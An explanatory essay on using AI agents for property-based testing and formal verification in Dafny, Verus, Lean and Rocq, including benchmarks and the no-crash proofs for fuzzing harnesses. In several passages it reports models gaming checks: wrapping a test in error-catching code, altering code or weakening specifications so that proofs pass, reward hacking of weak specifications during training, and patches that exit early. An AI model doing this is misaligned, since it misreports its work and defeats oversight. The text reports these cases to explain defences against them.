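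The low rejection rate depended on careful filtering. A model discarded apparent false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every bug they reported. An agent in an ordinary coding loop sees unfiltered failures, and it may change correct code in response to a false alarm. A larger share of failures should be real faults in new code than in these mature programs, where most of the easy bugs are gone.

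The property being tested was stated in documentation for 78% of the tests by Maaz and colleagues' agent, and in code for 14%. A property taken from documentation cannot copy a fault from the code, but it can be wrong if the documentation is wrong or the model misunderstands it. The agent assumed, for example, that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday. For some years in the Julian calendar it returned another day, which the maintainers said was intended.

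A passing property test can also be worthless. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a test that passed because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that caught errors. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug. In another run, it found that a NumPy function that samples from a distribution of positive values sometimes returned negative ones. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers traced the fault to an unstable calculation and replaced the formula. A patch that only removed the minus signs would also have satisfied the property.

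Properties can guide an agent as it writes new code, as well as find bugs in existing code. Maaz and colleagues cite a 2025 system in which one model writes a program and another writes properties from the task description. Returning the failures to the first model gave better results than test-driven development with examples.

### Bugs that break implicit rules

Most of the wrong results above are logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. If a shop's software accepts a single-use voucher twice, it has a logic bug, even though nothing crashes and every memory access is legal. Fuzzers and memory checkers have no general rule for recognising such bugs.

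Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. The study included both detecting historical bugs and searching for previously unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best, so it makes sense to try a simple method before building a complex system around the model.

*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) asks a model for invariants, which are rules that should hold after a series of calls, instead of an exact output for each input. The model is less likely to get an invariant wrong than an exact output, but an invariant also lets more wrong outputs through. When the researchers put old bugs back into programs, this method detected nine more of them than a leading tool that has a model write unit tests.

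*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system in which a model adds short invariants to a program's source code, and the program checks them as it runs. A broken invariant can stop the program, much as a memory checker does when it finds a memory error, so a fuzzer can detect the violation.

A third approach uses a model as the oracle. *LogicHunter* (2026) is a fuzzer for frameworks used to build agents. When it finds suspicious behaviour, an agent looks up the documentation, inspects the running program and runs small experiments before deciding whether there is a bug. This oracle had a precision of 91%, compared with about 30% for the best earlier methods. The result suggests that these checks can remove many false alarms, at least for programs of this kind.

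### Rare inputs and unreliable references

Random inputs seldom meet rare conditions. If a fault appears on a share q of the inputs that a generator draws, the chance that N independent inputs all miss it is

(1 − q)^N.

With its default of 100 inputs, Hypothesis has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs and a 99.99% chance of missing one that affects one input in a million. Finding the rarer fault with 95% probability would take about three million inputs.

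A generator may also leave out inputs that matter. In one of Naziri and colleagues' runs, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the calls that caused it, so the test alone would not have revealed the bug. matklad recommends treating every bug that a fuzzer missed as a fault in the fuzzer, and changing the fuzzer so that it finds the bug before fixing the program.

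Specialised fuzzers are better than the agent's property tests at reaching unusual parts of a program. In 12 hours of testing GCC and Clang, MetaMut, a fuzzer for compilers, found 23 distinct crashes and the agent's tests found 4 others. The agent's tests reached only 73% to 79% as many branches as MetaMut, partly because they targeted 30 features in each compiler. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the fuzzer's inputs with properties that a model takes from the documentation. Fuzzing can still miss flaws. Anthropic describes how Claude looked for a security flaw in Ghostscript, a program for processing PostScript and PDF files, and found one only after fuzzing and manual analysis had turned up nothing significant.

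Some documented behaviour is hard to check because the program doesn't show it. Cronie never reports whether it has read a line as a job or as a setting. The agent worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows, before the line it was testing. An error then meant that cronie had read the line as a setting, which put the total over the limit.

Another problem with differential testing is that the reference may be wrong. In Naziri and colleagues' study, maintainers confirmed three bugs even in GCC, and if both programs make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. A reference may also do things that nobody asked for. *TestJack* (2026), which checks agents' solutions to benchmark tasks, compares each solution with a reference but also ties its tests to the wording of the task, so that not every difference from the reference counts as a fault.

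Two correct programs can also disagree. The C and C++ standards allow any result for certain illegal operations, so compilers may legitimately handle them differently. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, explain that random tests of compilers therefore need programs without such operations. Timing can also cause disagreements. In an example from Wayne's *NYC, New Webinar, Differential Testing* (2026), a web service succeeds in Python but times out after a model has translated it into Rust. On a second try, both versions succeed. The translation may have introduced a fault, or the original may sometimes time out too, so a single disagreement doesn't show that the translation is faulty.

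Finding a bug is often easier than fixing it well. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026) reports filing more than 500 bug reports in a month and worries about burdening maintainers when many of the bugs may never affect a user. A short failing input makes a bug easy to confirm, but many different patches can make that input pass. Keles argues that testing is most valuable during development, and warns that patching only the cases around each failure could go on forever. For example, if an agent changed the starting value of `largest` to -1, the property test would next fail on [-2]. If the agent kept lowering the starting value, the test would keep failing on lower numbers until the generator produced no list made up entirely of numbers below that value.

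## How Dafny checks a program, and how a model works with it

A property test of `largest` checks only the lists that its generator produces. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, can prove the same two properties for every non-empty list of integers. It turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas about numbers, lists and similar data. Someone has to specify what the program should do and usually also write part of the reasoning that shows it does. Models can now write much of that reasoning.

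### Contracts, invariants and termination measures

A Dafny method states its specification before its code:

```dafny
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
  ensures best in numbers
```

Here `seq<int>` is a list of integers, `|numbers|` is its length and `==>` means "implies". The `requires` line is a precondition, which Dafny assumes is true when the method starts. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which Dafny must prove are true when the method ends. These postconditions are that no element exceeds the result and that the result is in the list. Wherever code calls `Largest`, Dafny must prove that the list is not empty, so `Largest` doesn't need a defined result for an empty list.

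A caller can rely only on a method's postconditions, because Dafny ignores the bodies of other methods while it checks the one that calls them, according to its getting-started guide. If `Largest` had only the first postcondition, a caller could not prove that the answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7, because 8 is also at least as large as every element. This rule keeps each proof small. It also lets an agent rewrite a method's body without breaking its callers' proofs, as long as the contract (the preconditions and postconditions) stays the same.

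Dafny cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier assumes that the variables a loop changes could have any values that satisfy the invariant at the start of a pass, and it discards all other facts about them. The proof can therefore use a fact about `best` that is obvious from the line above the loop only if that fact appears in the invariant.

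Dafny also needs a termination measure, written after the keyword `decreases`, because an invariant does not show that a loop ends. A loop with an empty body, for example, preserves every invariant and may run forever. The measure is usually a whole number that gets smaller on every pass and cannot fall below zero. For a loop that counts `i` up to `n`, Dafny tries `n - i` automatically.

Dafny also automatically checks that the code never reads past the end of a list or divides by zero. The compiler leaves the specification and proof annotations out of the finished program, so they do not slow it down.

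### From annotated code to the solver

The proof of a loop has three parts:

1. **Entry.** The invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop.
2. **Preservation.** If the invariant and the loop condition both hold, the invariant holds again after one pass.
3. **Exit.** If the invariant holds and the loop condition does not, the postcondition follows.

By induction, entry and preservation show that the invariant is true after any number of passes. The termination measure shows that the loop ends, and the exit condition then gives the result.

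Dafny turns each part into verification conditions, which are formulas that must hold for every input. It handles assignments by substitution. If a formula F must be true after `x := Y`, then F with Y in place of x must be true before it. For example, if `i <= |numbers|` must hold after `i := i + 1`, then `i + 1 <= |numbers|` must hold before it. It does, because the loop body runs only when `i < |numbers|` and both sides are whole numbers.

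One invariant of `Largest` is that `best` is at least as large as every element seen so far. Its preservation condition is:

if 0 ≤ i < |numbers|, and numbers[k] ≤ best for every k from 0 to i − 1,

then numbers[k] ≤ best′ for every k from 0 to i,

where best′ is the value of `best` after the pass, which is the larger of best and numbers[i].

To check this condition, Dafny gives its solver, Z3, the assumptions together with the opposite of the conclusion. If Z3 can show that no values make all of them true, the condition holds. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through the steps for a nearly identical function. The opposite of the conclusion is that some element exceeds the new bound, best′. The solver calls that element's position j and considers two cases. If j < i, the invariant gives numbers[j] ≤ best, and best′ is at least as large as best. If j = i, then best′ is at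 least numbers[j] by definition. Both cases contradict the assumption that numbers[j] exceeds best′, so there is no counterexample. The real query is about 6,000 lines long, because the verification tool adds general rules about lists and other data.

### Verifying the running example

Here is the body of the faulty version, which starts from 0, with a full set of invariants:

```dafny
{
  best := 0;
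  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= best
    invariant best in numbers
    decreases |numbers| - i
  {
    if numbers[i] > best {
      best := numbers[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny rejects this because the invariant `best in numbers` fails at entry. Substituting 0 for `best` gives `0 in numbers`, and the precondition does not guarantee that. The list [-1] is a counterexample. Every other condition holds, including termination.

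A model might try to get the program to verify by weakening the invariant to `best == 0 || best in numbers`, where `||` means "or". The weaker invariant holds at entry, and every pass preserves it. But at exit it allows `best` to be 0 when 0 is not in the list, so the second postcondition fails. No invariant can make the program verify, because it returns the wrong answer for [-1].

The repair changes one line of code:

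```dafny
method Largest(numbers: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |numbers| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= best
  ensures best in numbers
{
  best := numbers[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |numbers|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |numbers|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= best
    invariant best in numbers
    decreases |numbers| - i
  {
    if numbers[i] > best {
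      best := numbers[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

All the conditions now hold:

| Invariant | At entry | After each pass | At exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i` lies between 0 and the length | `i` is 0 | `i` was below the length and rises by 1 | `i` equals the length |
| No element before position `i` exceeds `best` | There are no such elements | `best` is at least its old value and at least `numbers[i]` | No element of the list exceeds `best`, the first postcondition |
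| `best` is in the list | `numbers[0]` exists because the list is not empty | `best` keeps its value or becomes `numbers[i]` | The second postcondition |

As in the property test, the specification needs both conditions. The function in Shah and colleagues' example also starts from 0, and it verifies because its specification requires only an upper bound.

### The repair cycle

An agent rarely gets all the invariants right at once. It proposes annotations, runs Dafny, reads which condition failed and revises. Suppose it has the corrected code and the contract of `Largest`, but no invariants:

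| Round | Change | What Dafny reports | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Neither postcondition is proved | Nothing is known about `best` after the loop |
| 2 | Add "no element before position `i` exceeds `best`" | An index in the invariant may be out of range | Nothing keeps `i` within the list |
| 3 | Add "`i` is at least 0 and below the length" | The loop does not maintain this invariant | The last pass makes `i` equal to the length |
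| 4 | Change it to "at least 0 and at most the length" | The second postcondition is not proved | Nothing says where `best` came from |
| 5 | Add "`best` is in the list" | No errors | |

The mistakes in rounds 2 and 3 are common enough that the getting-started guide uses both to teach invariants. In each round, the message narrows the problem to one line and one kind of failure, which is much more information than a failing integration test usually gives.

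Dafny's error messages don't distinguish a false statement from a true one that the solver couldn't prove. In the reference manual's examples, the error is that a postcondition "might not hold", and the wording is the same in either case. The manual recommends using the substitution rule to move the failed condition backwards through the code, one assertion at a time, until the cause is clear. For the faulty `Largest`, one step back from the loop gives `assert 0 in numbers`, which makes the mistake easy to see.

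Vague feedback can send a model in the wrong direction. In an example from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model proposed invariants that were true but too weak. When told only that, it replaced one of them with another guess. The researchers then had the model write out its proof in ordinary language so that the feedback could identify the wrong step.

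### Failures that do not mean the code is wrong

Correct code with correct invariants can still fail verification because the solver cannot prove some facts without extra assertions or lemmas (separately proved helper facts). In the dataset used by *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), 56% of the programs needed them, and it was hard to predict which ones. Many of these facts look trivial. In an example from *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025), proving that a set contained in a larger one has fewer elements requires the user to first assert that subtracting the larger set from the smaller one leaves nothing. This is obvious to a person, but the solver works on low-level formulas that no longer mention sets as such.

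Statements that begin "for all" cause much of this trouble. A solver cannot try every possible value, so it applies such a statement only when a matching expression, called a trigger, appears in the proof. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (Vakil Ghahani and Kapritsos, 2026) gives the example of a library where nobody may hold more than one book. Dafny fails to prove that borrowing and returning preserve this rule, and reports only the postcondition it could not prove. The missing hint introduces an arbitrary borrower and mentions the rule for that person, which supplies the trigger. The paper's tool, ProofSaX, searches for such hints systematically, without a language model. It splits a failed proof into cases and tries only hints that could affect the solver. It found the last missing annotation in 86 of 103 tasks, taking between a minute and two hours.

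The solver can also run out of time. A timeout gives an agent less information than an ordinary failure because Dafny by default names only the method that timed out, according to its documentation on difficult assertions. The agent can ask Dafny to check the assertions in separate batches to find the one that is slow to verify.

Proofs can break after edits that should make no difference. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) shows a function that adds two fractions and has two postconditions. The function verified in Dafny 3.13.1 but not in Dafny 4. Even in the older version, deleting one postcondition made the other fail, although an assertion in the body stated the deleted fact. Adding a line that stored the sum in an unused variable also broke the proof.

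Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* by shuffling the order of the statements in solver queries, which leaves their meaning unchanged. They ran about 60,000 variants on Z3 and another solver, cvc5. When every variant of a query finished, they called the query unstable if the standard deviation of the running times was at least as large as the mean. Among randomly chosen queries, 0% to 9% were unstable, depending on the source and the solver. The highest rate was 29%, for a set of hard queries on Z3. None of the queries came from Dafny, so the rates may not apply to it. Some queries that took Z3 nearly 16 minutes in their original order took almost no time in a different order, so in an automated loop it may be worth reordering a slow proof before rewriting it.

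Proofs tend to become less stable as a project grows. *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* (Ho and Pit-Claudel, 2024) describes proofs that gradually lose stability until verification time increases dramatically. Irrelevant facts in the query are one known cause, according to *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025). An agent that adds an assertion after every failure may therefore make the next failure more likely. The study that reported the 56% figure also found that repeated repair produced much longer solutions than handwritten ones, because the patches accumulated.

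All of these are false rejections, and they can lead an agent to change correct code until the solver accepts it. The systems below differ mainly in how they prevent this and how they supply the missing hints.

### Inserting annotations one at a time

The simplest design adds annotations and leaves the code unchanged. Dafny's website describes dafny-annotator, which shows a model the method and asks for five candidate annotations, but not their positions. The tool then tries each candidate at every legal position and keeps the first one that Dafny can prove. It repeats this until the whole method verifies, up to five times. For example, a method that finds an integer square root by counting up has correct code and a correct specification, but Dafny cannot verify it until someone adds the invariant `r*r <= N`.

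This search is greedy, meaning it keeps whatever works now and never revisits that choice. It has trouble with invariants that depend on each other. For example, the getting-started guide has a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The loop stores two neighbouring numbers, `a` and `b`, and replaces them with `b` and `a + b`. It needs one invariant for each variable, and neither can be proved without the other. The greedy search would reject both unless the model wrote them as a single annotation.

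The developers tested the tool on 83 programs that Dafny could not verify without annotations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded on 15.7% of them. After training on existing Dafny programs and on synthetic ones that cost $10 to generate, it succeeded on 50.6%. The test left out 243 programs that needed no annotations, which makes this figure look low beside the scores below. Counting those programs as successes would raise it to 87%.

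### Protecting the code and pruning invariants

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) lets the model rewrite the whole file, which makes it easier to place annotations in nested loops but also lets the model change the program. In one case, a model changed a starting value from `a+1` to `a`, which made the program easier to prove, so the result was meaningless. DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from each attempt, compares the remaining code with the original, and rejects the attempt if anything differs.

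DafnyPro also prunes invariants. Models often add clauses that the proof does not need, and if the loop fails to preserve one, the model may use its next few attempts to repair it. DafnyPro deletes the clauses that fail and runs Dafny again. If Dafny still cannot prove the postcondition, DafnyPro restores them, since the proof may need them. Finally, DafnyPro gives the model eight general hints written by an expert. One is to assert that an array equals the slice of itself from beginning to end, a fact that proofs often need but Dafny does not derive on its own.

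The test was DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs whose invariants and assertions the model has to restore. With up to ten attempts per program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, verified 86%. That was 16 percentage points more than it verified with only Dafny's error messages. The hints contributed about 10 points and pruning about 3. Most of the rest came from repairing 70 benchmark programs that did not compile, which is unrelated to the method.

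### Reviewing attempts and remembering them

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that can write the program as well as the proof. One model, the proposer, writes a complete Dafny file. Automatic checks confirm that the original contract is still there and search for commands that make Dafny accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`. Dafny then checks the file and sometimes returns a concrete counterexample with its error messages. A second model looks for subtler ways of cheating. If any stage rejects the file, the proposer receives the reasons, its previous attempt in full, and a notebook of lessons that a model rewrites after every round.

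AxDafny verified 92.7% of DafnyBench using Gemini 3.1 Pro with up to 20 attempts, while a single attempt by the same model verified 68.5%. With GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, the score rose from 54.6% to 88.9%. Most of the gain came in the first five rounds. On a new set of 250 contest problems, where the model also had to write the code, AxDafny verified 56.4%, while a single attempt by GPT-5.5 verified 11.6%. AxDafny's success rate fell from 75% on the easy problems to 28% on the hard ones.

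These comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. Twenty independent attempts would also have beaten one, and Breen and colleagues do not report that baseline. AxDafny's lead over DafnyPro also does not show that its design is better, because AxDafny used much newer models. Retrying is safer with Dafny than with example tests, because Dafny accepts almost no programs that violate the formal specification.

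### Testing invariants before proving them

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, start from a published algorithm instead of a finished program. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, follows ten steps:

1. Rewrite the algorithm as pseudocode and list any ambiguities.
2. Write the preconditions and postconditions. A person reviews and approves the pseudocode and this contract, and a tool then locks the contract.
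3. Generate a Python version and a Dafny version.
4. Run the Python version on random inputs and check the contract.
5. Write the invariants and termination measures.
6. Test the invariants in Python and plan the lemmas.
7. Draft the whole proof without running Dafny.
8. Verify each condition separately.
9. Restructure the proof until the whole file verifies, then check it for unproved assumptions.
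10. Save the records and lessons for later proofs.

Step 6 uses three tests. One is a truth test, which runs the program and checks whether each invariant is true when it should be. The faulty `largest` returns the right answer on [5, 3, 7], but the test would still reject the invariant "`best` is in the list", because `best` is 0 before the first pass and 0 is not in the list.

The next test looks for invariants that are true in every real run but too weak to prove. In the Fibonacci loop, suppose the only invariant is that `b` is Fibonacci number `i`. When `i` is 5, `a` is 3 and `b` is 5. The test changes `a` to, say, 100. The invariant is still true, since it does not mention `a`, but after one more pass `b` is 105 instead of 8. The loop does not preserve the invariant from every state that satisfies it, so the proof would fail. A counterexample like this shows the agent that it needs another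 invariant about `a`. The third test removes one clause at a time and repeats the search to find which clauses are needed.

The tests can't prove that a condition is true, but they are a good way to tell false conditions from true ones that the solver fails to prove. Wesselink and colleagues reran the tests on seven conditions that still failed after every technique for helping the solver, and all seven turned out to be false.

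Much of the remaining work went into making true statements easy enough for Z3 to prove. The main method of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the points in a network that every route to a given place must pass through, still had 36 timeouts after the agent had hidden some of its definitions from the solver. The agent then hid all of them and moved the reasoning into lemmas that each revealed only the definitions they needed. This eliminated the timeouts and cut the solver's workload from about 2.1 billion units to 144 million. Checking assertions separately reduced the workload of another proof by 95% but caused a third proof to run out of memory, so the workflow includes measuring the effect each time.

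The result was 37 verified algorithms in more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. They include the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a network stays connected after losing any two points. Nobody is known to have verified this test by machine before. Nineteen of the algorithms took a day or less from the first version of the specification to the finished proof. The slowest took 123 days, including long periods when the work had stalled. Another algorithm was still unfinished at 16,658 lines.

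These algorithms are famous, and the models were probably trained on text about them. For at least one, the agent could also consult an earlier proof in another system. The paper does not compare the agent's results with those of human experts or a simpler workflow, so it does not show which of the ten steps matter most. The results do show that an agent can now carry out proofs of several thousand lines with a person mainly supervising, at least when the algorithm is well documented.

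### How Verus and Lean differ

Verus checks programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. As in Dafny, the model writes contracts and invariants around executable code, and an SMT solver fills in most of the proof. In Lean, the model has to write far more of the proof itself. It works step by step, often drawing on a library of hundreds of thousands of theorems, and after each step Lean displays the known facts and what remains to be proved. Tan suggests that this extra work is a main reason models have succeeded less often in Lean than in Dafny. However, when a proof fails, Lean shows exactly where it got stuck, while Dafny may simply time out. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (2025) adds a similar display to Dafny and turns the finished steps back into ordinary Dafny code.

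The two approaches also differ in what a user has to trust. Lean's kernel, a central component, rechecks every finished proof. Dafny normally accepts Z3's result without rechecking it, and Z3 has more than 519,000 lines of code. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Their solver has about 13,600 lines, and each time it confirms a condition, it produces a proof that a separate program can check. It solved 74% of a large set of Dafny queries, so it cannot yet replace Z3.

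## What proof-checked coding has achieved

The systems described so far mostly add proofs to programs that already exist. In a harder task, a model gets only a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, and contrast it with vibe coding, where a model writes code from a description in ordinary language and proves nothing about the code.

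### Programs from formal specifications

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from sources such as programming problems, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of NumPy, a mathematics library for Python. After compilation and quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments.

One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification defines which number a list represents and requires the output to represent the sum of the inputs, but it doesn't include a method for adding. The model receives a file with gaps for the code and the proof. A script searches the model's text for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The proof checker then runs on the whole file, and any errors go back to the model. On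 most tasks, models had five attempts.

Models available in 2025 solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. The success rate on the easier task of proving a finished Dafny program had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

The gap between Dafny and Verus is surprising because both rely on an SMT solver and most of the Verus tasks are translations of the Dafny ones. One likely reason is that Verus checks Rust code, whose integers have a limited range, while Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. The Verus version of the binary addition task stores digits as 8-bit integers, so the proof must also show that no intermediate result overflows. Bursuc and colleagues also think their Verus prompt might have benefited from examples of common lemmas, so better instructions could close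 some of the gap.

Lean leaves more of the proof to the model, but the Lean tasks were also different. Of the 6,368 that passed the quality checks, 4,006 came from FVAPPS, a collection with no Dafny or Verus version in the benchmark. FVAPPS tasks require several functions that work together. One requires the insert and remove operations of a heap, a structure that gives quick access to its smallest or largest item, and a proof that removing the items one by one gives a sorted list. The 27% therefore probably understates how well the models would have done in Lean on the Dafny tasks.

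Later systems have done better in Lean. In 2026, Tan compared two ways of using the same model on a small set of the benchmark's Lean tasks. Repairing the solution from error messages solved 46.2% of them, while splitting the proof into smaller goals and revising the parts that failed solved 69.2%. In Dafny, AxDafny scored 56.4% on new contest problems, below the 82% on the benchmark, even though it used newer models. This is probably because the contest problems were much harder.

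### Whole projects

In a larger project, a proof about one function may depend on lemmas in other files, and a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 such projects in Lean. They translated 30 from widely used Python libraries and 13 from projects in Dafny, Verus or Rocq (a proof language similar to Lean, formerly called Coq). The Lean versions are new, so models cannot have memorised finished Lean proofs for them.

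The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. In the main test, the agent has to write every function and prove that its code meets every specification. One specification for a bank ledger, for example, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Code that reported a zero balance for every account would satisfy it, so other specifications have to constrain the same functions. To prevent the agent from weakening a specification, the grader starts with a fresh version of the project and copies in only the parts that the agent was allowed to write.

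A project counts as solved only if the agent proves all its specifications. Ye and colleagues use this rule because an unproved specification leaves room for a bug that proving it would have caught, and because easy specifications could inflate a partial score. The rule is demanding because the average project has 63 specifications. An agent with an independent 99% chance of proving each one would solve only 53% of projects of that size.

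The best of the four configurations that Ye and colleagues tested solved 27 of the 43 projects, or 63%. On the hardest projects, it did not prove a single specification, so strict scoring does not explain all the failures. Every configuration failed on the same ten projects, even when the agents received working code and had to write only the proofs. These projects had many specifications about protocol consistency, mathematical theories defined within the project, or rules that span several modules. The agents tried to prove each specification separately instead of building the library of shared lemmas they needed.

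Letting agents write the code helped on some projects and hurt on others. An agent could avoid an algorithm that was hard to verify by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. The simpler algorithm may be slower, though, and a specification that covers only the output would not prevent this. On harder projects, agents' rewrites broke existing proofs or stopped other parts of the project from compiling.

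Agents do better when the code and the theorem are fixed. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent specialised in Rocq proofs. The agent succeeded on more than 90% of its targets in Parcas, a project published after the agent's underlying model was released, and cost much less than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Its success rate is a share of individual proofs, so it is not comparable with Vero's 63%.

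Human guidance also makes longer proofs possible. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou describes how Claude Code wrote a Rocq proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. A person guided the work but wrote none of the proof. Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related stage, and Claude used their proof as a template, so the result does not show how long Claude would have taken without it.

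### Training on the verifier's verdicts

A proof checker can also help train a model. Tan used reinforcement learning to train open models on Dafny tasks. For each task, the model generates a group of candidate solutions. Software assembles each candidate into a complete program, runs the compiler and verifier on it, and computes a reward from the results. Training then raises the probability of candidates that scored above the group's average. The method needs no example solutions, which is useful because there is little verified code to learn from.

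In the first experiments, the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. For example, if the specification of `Largest` required only that the result be in the list, a program that returned the first element would pass verification and receive the full reward. In an ordinary coding loop, such a false acceptance lets one incorrect program through, but in training it also makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

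Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its work over several turns using the verifier's messages. On the filtered tasks, the share of programs that verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller than in the first experiments, but it is much better evidence that the models learned to write verified code. General models had already solved a larger share of the vericoding benchmark's Dafny tasks, so the result shows that the training method works but is not a new record.

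### No-crash proofs for existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem reported a project that applied proofs to software whose developers had never planned for them. The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Each project already has at least one fuzzing harness. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned these harnesses into theorems:

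1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It includes memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem: for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
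4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

Nobody has to write a specification. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. If one compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem covers that property too. The theorem is about the compiled program, so a bug in the C compiler could not make it false.

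The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude attempted more than 239 targets, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of those it could not prove.

The work found hundreds of bugs in these libraries, even though fuzzers had already tested them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach, but a correct proof covers every input that the theorem describes.

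An agent that is allowed to patch the library could cheat by making the program exit immediately, so that it never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total at 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Because Rocq's kernel checks every step, people need to review only the trusted base, which consists of the harness, the theorem, the descriptions of the processor and Linux, and the proof checker with the computer it runs on.

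The theorems cover only programs that run in a single thread, include all the library code they need and have a fixed memory budget. Raising the 64 MB limit requires generating and proving a new theorem. Most computers do not use RISC-V processors, and compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code that the proof does not cover. Anyone who uses the library can still benefit from the bug fixes.

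Proofs for common processors are starting to appear. The security company Zellic has published what it believes is the first end-to-end proof of how a Linux process runs a 64-bit x86 program of this kind. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V ones but far more widely used.

A more serious limit is that each proof covers only the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it uses the total size of the stream instead. The harness reads only once, so the bug has no effect and the no-crash theorem is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain after the first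 read. The function allows the second request because 40 is less than 64, and it reads 16 bytes past the end.

Across 29 libraries with published proofs, the harnesses used an average of 22.1% of each library's functions. They used 58% of the functions in zlib, a compression library, and 6.5% of those in cJSON, a JSON parser. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

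Lim and colleagues wrote broader harnesses for the same 29 libraries, covering 89.3% of the functions on average. The harnesses use the input bytes to choose a sequence of calls and skip any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream. A theorem about such a harness would apply to nearly every legal use of the library, but it would be harder to prove because the proof would need an invariant that holds after any number of calls, for example, that the reading position never passes the end of the stream. They have published the harnesses as challenges for other researchers and have also used them for ordinary fuzzing, which has revealed new bugs.

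### Verified compression and a copy of Python

A no-crash theorem says little about whether a program gives the right answer. For some programs, a stronger theorem is easy to state. A team of ten agents built and verified lean-zip, a version of zlib written in Lean. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(d, v)) = d

for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1 gigabyte and every compression level v. The level controls how hard the program tries to make the data smaller.

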